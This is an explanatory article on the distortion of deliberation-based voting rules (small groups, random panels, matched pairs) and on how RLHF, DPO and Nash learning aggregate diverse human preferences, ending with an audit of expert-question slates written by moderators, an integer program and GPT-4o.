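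The figure of 4.414, or 3 + √2, comes from a separate analysis of three alternatives, because squaring the bound for two alternatives gives only a weaker bound of 5.83. The 4.414 bound is exact for rules that may pick any member of the uncovered set. In the worst case, W, X and Y are on a line in that order, one unit apart, with about 71 percent of voters near X and 29 percent near Y. Everyone prefers X to W. But half of all pairs consist of two voters near X, who are about equally far from W and Y and may choose W over Y. The other half include at least one voter near Y and may choose Y over X. W can therefore beat Y while Y beats X, so the rule can elect W even though its total distance from voters is 4.414 times that of X.

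Pairs do better in the random choice model because two people with equal and opposite biases each win half the time. In the averaging model they tie, and in the worst case every such tie goes the wrong way.

With groups of three, the averaging model achieves a bound below 3, the limit for deterministic voting rules. The random choice model's bound of 2.31 was also lower than that of any known randomized voting rule when the work appeared, but in 2026 Cai and colleagues found a rule with a bound of 2.1248. No rule that uses only rankings can get below about 2.11, so none can match the bound of 1.91 for groups of four. However, the groups use information that these rules don't have. Each group reports only which alternative it chose, but that choice depends on how strongly its members hold their preferences, which ranked ballots don't record.

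Larger groups bring the distortion close to 1. In the averaging model it is 1 + O(1/k), and no rule can approach 1 faster. The quantity θ measures how far the mean of a group's average bias can lie above its median. As groups grow, the distribution of that average approaches a bell curve, whose mean and median are equal. For odd k, moving W's supporters to distance 1/(k + 1) from W gives an average bias of 1/(k + 1), and Goel, Goyal and Munagala conjecture that electorates of this form are the worst possible. If the conjecture is true, groups of five have a distortion of at most 1.96. In the random choice model, the proven bound falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of the group size.

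### One large panel

A citizens' assembly takes a different approach, with one random panel deliberating on behalf of everyone. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, assumed that such a panel finds the alternative with the smallest total distance to its own members. They proved that, with m alternatives, a distortion of 1 + ε takes a panel of size on the order of

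ln(m/ε) / ε²

and that no other way of selecting the panel can improve on this order. The size does not depend on the population. For ε = 0.1, going from 10 alternatives to 10,000 makes the required panel about 2.5 times as large.

If the number of alternatives is unlimited, a panel of k people out of n has a distortion of 3 − 2k/n, because each possible panel may have its own favourite alternative. For 100 people out of 10,000, the distortion is 2.98. An unlucky random draw can also produce a panel whose cost ratio grows with the population. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that a selection method called Fair Greedy Capture, which gives every large enough cluster of similar people seats on the panel, keeps the ratio below a constant for every panel it can select. The panel size proven to be sufficient for this method is larger, with ε³ in place of ε².

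In the averaging model, each small group needs only about 1/ε members regardless of the number of alternatives, m, although the total number of people still grows with the logarithm of m. Goel, Goyal and Munagala argue that the size of each conversation matters more than the total, because a panel of several hundred is unlikely to work out what is best for all its members. They cite research that people become less candid in meetings of more than eight, and note that online deliberation platforms already divide participants into groups of 3 to 15.

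Small-group deliberation requires more decisions, since 100 alternatives form 4,950 pairs to compare. In the averaging model, a group can cover every pair by ranking all 100 alternatives, but that is a lot for three people to discuss. In the random choice model, each group handles at most 50 non-overlapping pairs, and the number of groups needed grows slightly faster than the number of alternatives.

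### Deliberation via matching

The weak results for pairs left open whether two-person conversations could do better under another protocol. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *Deliberation via Matching*, showed that they can if the organizer chooses who talks to whom:

1. For each pair of alternatives, A and B, ask the voters which one they prefer.
2. Match as many voters as possible with someone who disagrees, using each voter at most once. Any voters left over all belong to the majority.
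3. Let each matched pair choose between A and B, as in the averaging model.
4. Give each alternative one point per individual vote and w points per pair that chose it, and convert the points into shares.
5. Apply a tournament rule to the shares.

In *The Power of Two*, Ye (2026) gives the example of a hiring committee in which 50 members slightly prefer X and 49 strongly prefer Y. X wins an ordinary vote. Matching supporters of X with supporters of Y creates 49 pairs. In each pair, the supporter of Y has more at stake, so all 49 pairs choose Y. If each pair's decision counts as one vote (w = 1) in addition to the individual votes, Y wins by 98 points to 50.

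Matching also protects a majority better than random pairing does. Suppose 70 voters are at X, 30 are at W, and all ties go to W. Random pairs choose W whenever they include at least one of its supporters, which happens 51 percent of the time. W therefore wins, even though its total distance from the voters is 70/30, or about 2.33, times that of X. Matching lets each supporter of W win over only one opponent, which leaves 40 supporters of X unpaired. W gets 30 votes and 30 pairs, a total of 60 points, and loses to the 70 individual votes for X. W would need at least a third of the electorate to win this contest, which limits the ratio of total distances to 2.

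The same limit holds for any two alternatives. Let S be A's votes plus the number of pairs that chose A, with n voters in total. Each of A's supporters is at least half the distance between A and B away from B, and the two members of a pair that chose A have a combined distance to B of at least that full distance. This gives a lower bound on B's total distance from the voters, which Munagala and colleagues use to show that A's total distance is at most 2n/S − 1 times B's. If A is the winner, S is at least 2n/3, so the factor is at most 2. Given individual preferences and the decisions of pairs, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2, and no randomized rule can guarantee one below 1.5.

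With more alternatives, Copeland and w = 1 give a distortion of exactly 4. To reach 3, Munagala and colleagues set w to √3 − 1, about 0.73, and replaced Copeland with a weighted version of the uncovered set. An alternative A is in this set if, for every rival B, either A has a share of at least 36.6 percent against B, or A has at least 36.6 percent against some C that has at least 63.4 percent against B. The high threshold for C against B makes up for the low threshold for A against C. Without deliberation, no deterministic tournament rule can achieve a distortion of 3.

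Even so, a distortion of 3 only matches the best deterministic rule that uses full rankings, and no other settings of this protocol improve on it. With three or more alternatives, conversations between two people have therefore not yet been shown to beat voting in the averaging model. The best possible distortion for deterministic rules that use these conversations is between 2 and 3.

Matching needs only a random sample of voters for each pair of alternatives, so in a large population almost nobody has to compare more than one pair or join more than one conversation.

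### Do groups weigh intensity correctly?

All these gains depend on groups responding to how much their members care. If groups of three decided by majority vote, W would win half of the groups exactly when half the electorate preferred it. The procedure would then give the same result as the ordinary Copeland rule, which has a distortion of 5.

Exaggeration could produce this outcome. Two members with biases of −0.3 should outweigh one with a bias of 0.5, but if the third member acts as though her bias were 1, the group sides with her. The others can exaggerate too. Once everyone claims the maximum, the averaging model becomes a majority vote within each group, and in the random choice model each side's chances depend only on its number of members. Matched pairs would always tie. The distortion proofs are based on members' true biases and do not cover whether members have a reason to reveal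 them.

Support for the assumption that groups favour the member with the most at stake is theoretical. Neither Goel, Goyal and Munagala nor Munagala and colleagues tested it by observing real groups. The psychology they cite is mainly about group size. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, people went along with a group's wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and Goel, Goyal and Munagala take this as evidence that conformity sets in at around five people. This supports keeping groups small, but it doesn't show that people yield to someone who cares more, because Asch's subjects were yielding on a question of fact.

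Conformity is also a problem for the model, because a group of three improves on a vote only when one member with strong feelings prevails over two with weak ones, and that member is the one under pressure to conform. Matched pairs avoid this problem because neither person faces a majority.

Groups might also respond to intensity, but too weakly. Goel, Goyal and Munagala studied a version of the random choice model in which a member's influence grows with the square root of her bias, so someone who cares 25 times as much has only 5 times the influence. The bound for groups of three rises from 2.31 to 2.98, and for very large groups it tends to 2 instead of 1.

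Larger groups cannot remove this error. Suppose 71 percent of voters have a bias of 0.17 towards W, and the other 29 percent are at X, with a bias of 1 towards it. Per 100 voters, the true biases add up to about 12 for W and 29 for X. If each bias is replaced by its square root, both totals are about 29, so W wins half of the groups even though X is clearly better.

In another version of the model, members change their minds less often than in the original. If they never do, each group adopts a random member's opinion, and deliberation provides no information beyond the vote shares.

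Some people dominate a discussion because they are confident or skilled at arguing, whatever their stake in the outcome. Goel, Goyal and Munagala leave this out of their models, along with the tendency to follow a political party's lead on unfamiliar topics. If persuasive people are spread evenly across both sides, their influence should partly cancel out over many random groups, though the discussions would still reveal less about how strongly people hold their preferences. Holding more conversations would not correct the bias if persuasive people were concentrated on one side.

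Both lines of work measure social cost by the positions people held before they talked. Munagala and colleagues defend this by noting that only a small sample deliberates about any pair of alternatives, so the wider population's opinions stay the same even if the participants change their minds. That justifies the benchmark, but a participant persuaded by new facts no longer represents the voters she was drawn from. Her group's decision then reflects what she has learned as well as how strongly people like her feel.

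## What the theory says about aligning AI with diverse preferences

Developers of language models also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and they too mostly collect choices without asking how strong those preferences are. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour.

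### RLHF as a vote

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen over another with an equal score, an 88 percent chance if its score is 2 higher, and a 99.8 percent chance if its score is 6 higher. If all users have the same tastes but choose with some noise, the fitted scores recover the true differences in utility. If users disagree, the procedure still produces a single set of scores, so it acts as a voting rule with users as voters and responses as alternatives.

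Suppose 60 users prefer A by 2 units of utility and 40 prefer B by 6, and each compares the two once. The first group picks A 88 percent of the time and the second 0.2 percent, so A wins about 53 percent of the comparisons and gets a slightly higher score, even though B's average utility is higher by (40 × 6 − 60 × 2)/100 = 1.2. The second group's stronger preferences have little effect on the score because tripling a user's gap from 2 to 6 raises the chance that she picks her favourite by only 12 percentage points.

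More data of the same kind would not help, because a different population could produce the same results. If all 100 users preferred A by 0.12, A would also win 53 percent of the comparisons, and it really would be the better response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such indistinguishable populations exist whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the utility gap.

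With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow the Borda rule, which ranks alternatives by their average vote share in head-to-head contests. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate, so responses that win more often score higher. This holds exactly if data are unlimited and every response can have its own score. Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable, and it can rank another response above one that a majority prefers to every other. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The same fitting procedure then ranks responses as the Copeland rule does.

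### Who connected the theory to AI

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues made the general case for using this theory in alignment in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argued that it can help decide which people give feedback, in what form, and how developers combine it. Charikar and colleagues observed in 2025 that RLHF collects the same information that a tournament rule uses. Munagala and colleagues credit Charikar and colleagues when naming RLHF as a setting where pairwise comparisons are a practical constraint. Some developers have people rank four to nine responses at once. For such data, Charikar and colleagues designed voting rules that need only each person's best and worst response in every set.

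Goel's own remarks on AI concern its use in deliberation. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* mentions in its introduction that AI can mediate discussions by summarizing and rephrasing people's views. The Stanford course that Goel teaches with the political scientist Alice Siu covers how AI might support the democratic process and why AI needs effective regulation. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) suggest that AI-assisted moderation could make deliberation affordable for far larger groups. These works do not address how people's preferences should shape an AI system.

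Goel's research connects most closely to the theory of RLHF through Mohak Goyal, his co-author on small-group deliberation, who has studied voters whose choices are noisy.

### Voters who choose with noise

In the standard model of metric distortion, a voter always ranks the nearer alternative higher, however small the difference. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, let voters make mistakes, and make them more often when two alternatives are almost equally far away. In their leading example, the odds that voter v ranks A above B are

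(d(v, B) / d(v, A))^θ

With θ = 2, a voter ranks A above B 80 percent of the time if A is half as far away as B, but only about 55 percent of the time if B is a tenth farther away than A. Larger values of θ mean less noise.

The noise makes vote shares more informative. Nearly indifferent voters, who cause the worst case for an ordinary majority vote, now split almost evenly and no longer outweigh voters with strong preferences. At θ = 2, Copeland's distortion in large elections is at most 2, compared with 5 without noise.

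Random dictatorship's distortion stays below 3 without noise, but at θ = 2 it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives. Suppose every voter is at distance 0.1 from the best alternative and 0.9 from each of 100 others. The best one wins every head-to-head contest with about 99 percent of the vote, so Copeland picks it. Random dictatorship picks a random voter's first choice, and the small chances of a mistake add up to a 55 percent chance (100/181) that this is one of the 100 others. The expected distance from voters to the winner is then 5.4 times the minimum.

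The distortion of Borda, the rule that RLHF resembles, depends on the amount of noise. Without noise, it is 2m − 1 for m alternatives. With noise, it stays below a constant if θ is at most 2 and otherwise grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), which is the square root of m at θ = 4.

### The distortion of alignment methods

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea directly to training methods. They dropped the distances and gave each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The distortion of a method is the worst case of

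(highest average utility of any permitted model) / (average utility of the trained model)

A model is permitted if its KL divergence from the reference model that training starts with is at most a set limit. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utility gaps multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes their choices less noisy.

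The example with 60 and 40 users fits this scheme with β = 6, which makes the gaps 1/3 and 1. If each user gets utility 0 from her less preferred response, A has an average utility of 0.2 and B has 0.4. A model that always answers A therefore achieves half the average utility of one that always answers B.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

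which is about 3.01 at β = 6. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It trains a model towards the equilibrium of the two-player voting game described earlier, with models' answers as the alternatives. Without a limit on divergence, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that also has the lowest possible metric distortion for randomized tournament rules. Even this method answers A in the example, because A wins 53 percent of the comparisons. Its guarantee only limits how costly such errors can be.

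Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF does worse. Without a limit on divergence, its distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that Borda's distortion is at most twice the lower bound above, or about 6.03 at β = 6. The same bound applies to RLHF when all pairs of responses are equally common in the data.

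Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when divergence is limited. If the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws, no function of β bounds the distortion. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these cases.

In 2026 Nika Haghtalab, one of the three, reached a milder conclusion with Oko, Ulichney and other colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that users compare and those that the reference model produces. For a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, they found that the distortion in a representative regime is on the order of β × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency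 in the comparisons and its frequency in the reference model's output. If a response can be up to 100 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 4.6. If the two distributions match, the distortion is on the order of β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

The two sets of results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues took the worst case over all mismatches, while Oko and colleagues measured how the loss depends on the mismatch. The two groups differ on how much this should worry developers. The subtitle of the 2026 work describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", and its lay summary says that disagreement among users does not usually make the method break down. That conclusion applies better to a developer who collects comparisons of the current model's own outputs than to one who reuses comparisons of another model's outputs. Nash learning does not require the comparisons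 to be of the current model's outputs.

### From elections to language models

The constants from metric distortion depend on the triangle inequality, so they do not apply to these results. Without distances or noise, Copeland and Borda have no finite distortion bound, even if each voter's utilities sum to one. Alipour and Goyal showed that with noise alone, both rules have a bound of roughly β, whatever the number of alternatives, while random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to that number. Copeland, which Goel and his co-authors use to combine group decisions, therefore performs well if either distances or noise are assumed.

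These guarantees require the noise to reflect how much people care. A user who slightly prefers shorter answers but picks them every time produces the same data as one who strongly prefers them. The bounds also weaken as choices become more consistent, since they grow with β.

Gölz and colleagues analysed one prompt at a time, as if each were a separate election, and assumed that the language model can learn the best behaviour for each. A real reward model, however, has to score all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, a reward model can score one response below another even when every user prefers the lower-scored one.

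Having many prompts also creates options that an election lacks. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) considered models that make many choices between two actions, for users whose utilities are linear in known features. They proved that a single model can match, exactly or as closely as desired, each user's expected welfare under random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen user picks the whole model. Users cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. A lone dissenter among 100 people would then reduce the others' welfare by a small, certain amount, instead of having a 1 percent chance of picking the whole model.

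A model can also treat users differently, for instance by using their saved instructions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average user but not particular groups, and studies whether a model that adapts to its user could provide the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

Voting theory also assumes a fixed list of alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and that the model changes as developers collect data. Under some voting rules, adding a paraphrase of one response can change the winner. Suppose 60 users prefer response C to D and 40 prefer D to C, with no noise in their answers. C wins under Borda. Now add a paraphrase of D that everyone likes slightly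 less than D. C still wins an average of 60 percent of its comparisons, but D now averages 70 percent, with 40 percent against C and 100 percent against the paraphrase, so D wins under Borda. C would still win under Copeland. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the space, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

The people who compare responses for RLHF work alone, while Goel's strongest bounds require people to talk to each other. If random groups of three from the original 100 users chose the response with the higher total utility, one supporter of B would outweigh two supporters of A, with a utility of 6 against 4. B would win in about 79 percent of the groups, although A wins 53 percent of the individual comparisons. The analyses of alignment methods by Gölz, Oko, Alipour and their co-authors all start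 from individual choices, so they do not show whether training on group decisions would produce this gain.

Developers might also learn about intensity without organizing discussions. If the same users compared A and B many times, developers could see the difference between 88 and 99.8 percent. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain structural assumptions, and evidence that the time a person takes to choose indicates something about how much she cares. Existing datasets often have too few votes per user for repeated comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions one with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

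### Auditing the questions put to experts

Goel has worked more directly on whether AI-written text represents a group. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and proposes questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, including Goel, Siu and Procaccia, 2025) presents a way to check whether the selected questions represent the participants. The team added it to the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which automatically moderates small video discussions and had served more than 30,000 people by 2025.

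The audit tests a slate of questions for justified representation. If n participants share k questions, any group of at least n/k people with a common interest deserves one of them. A slate fails if some unselected question, proposed by a participant, is worth more to every member of such a group than any question on the slate is to any member.

To estimate these values, De and colleagues use a language model's numerical representations of text, and assume that a participant values a question according to its similarity to her own. The audit then works as follows:

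1. Take a question that a participant proposed and a threshold value.
2. Count the participants who value this question above the threshold but value every question on the slate at or below it.
3. Repeat for all proposed questions and thresholds, and record the largest count, c.
4. Report the score c × k/n. A score below 1 means that the slate satisfies justified representation, and lower scores are better.

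For each question, the only thresholds that matter are the n participants' own values for the slate. Checking them one by one takes on the order of mn² steps for m questions. De and colleagues reduced this to mn log n by sorting the participants and lowering the threshold in a single pass, adding people to the dissatisfied group and removing them as it falls.

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 past sessions, eight from a 2023 poll on American democratic reform and four from forums that Meta sponsored on AI chatbots and agents. Each session had 48 to 293 proposed questions, with each question counted as one participant, and a slate of 7 to 11 questions. They compared the moderators' choices with random selection, with the best-scoring slate of participants' own questions that an integer program could find, and with 100 slates per session written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The averages in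 the table are calculated from their results for the individual sessions.

| Slate | Average score | Sessions with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection (average) | 1.25 | 0 of 12 |
| Chosen by moderators | 1.10 | 6 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average) | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.44 | 12 of 12 |
| Selected by integer program | 0.37 | 12 of 12 |

The first session had 57 participants and 8 questions, so a group needed 8 people to deserve a question. The largest dissatisfied group had 6 members under the moderator's slate, and 3 under both the integer program's slate and the best AI-written slate. The moderators' worst slate, from a 2023 session on chatbots, scored 2.23, while random selection averaged 1.27 in that session.

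The integer program's slate and the best of the 100 AI-written slates have an advantage because both were chosen using the audit's own score. The average AI-written slate is a fairer comparison with the moderators' slate, and it scored better in 10 of the 12 sessions. The best AI-written slate beat the integer program's in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six, including all four of the larger Meta sessions. The integer program can take too long to find the optimal selection during a live event with many participants, but people may trust its slate more because it consists of participants' own questions.

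All these scores depend on the similarity measure. In a test on question pairs from the website Quora, it scored a random duplicate pair as more similar than a random non-duplicate pair about 87 percent of the time. But De and colleagues worked with past events, so they could not ask participants which slate they preferred. Someone who asked about the cost of new voting machines may care more about gerrymandering, but the audit would still count her as represented by another question about costs.
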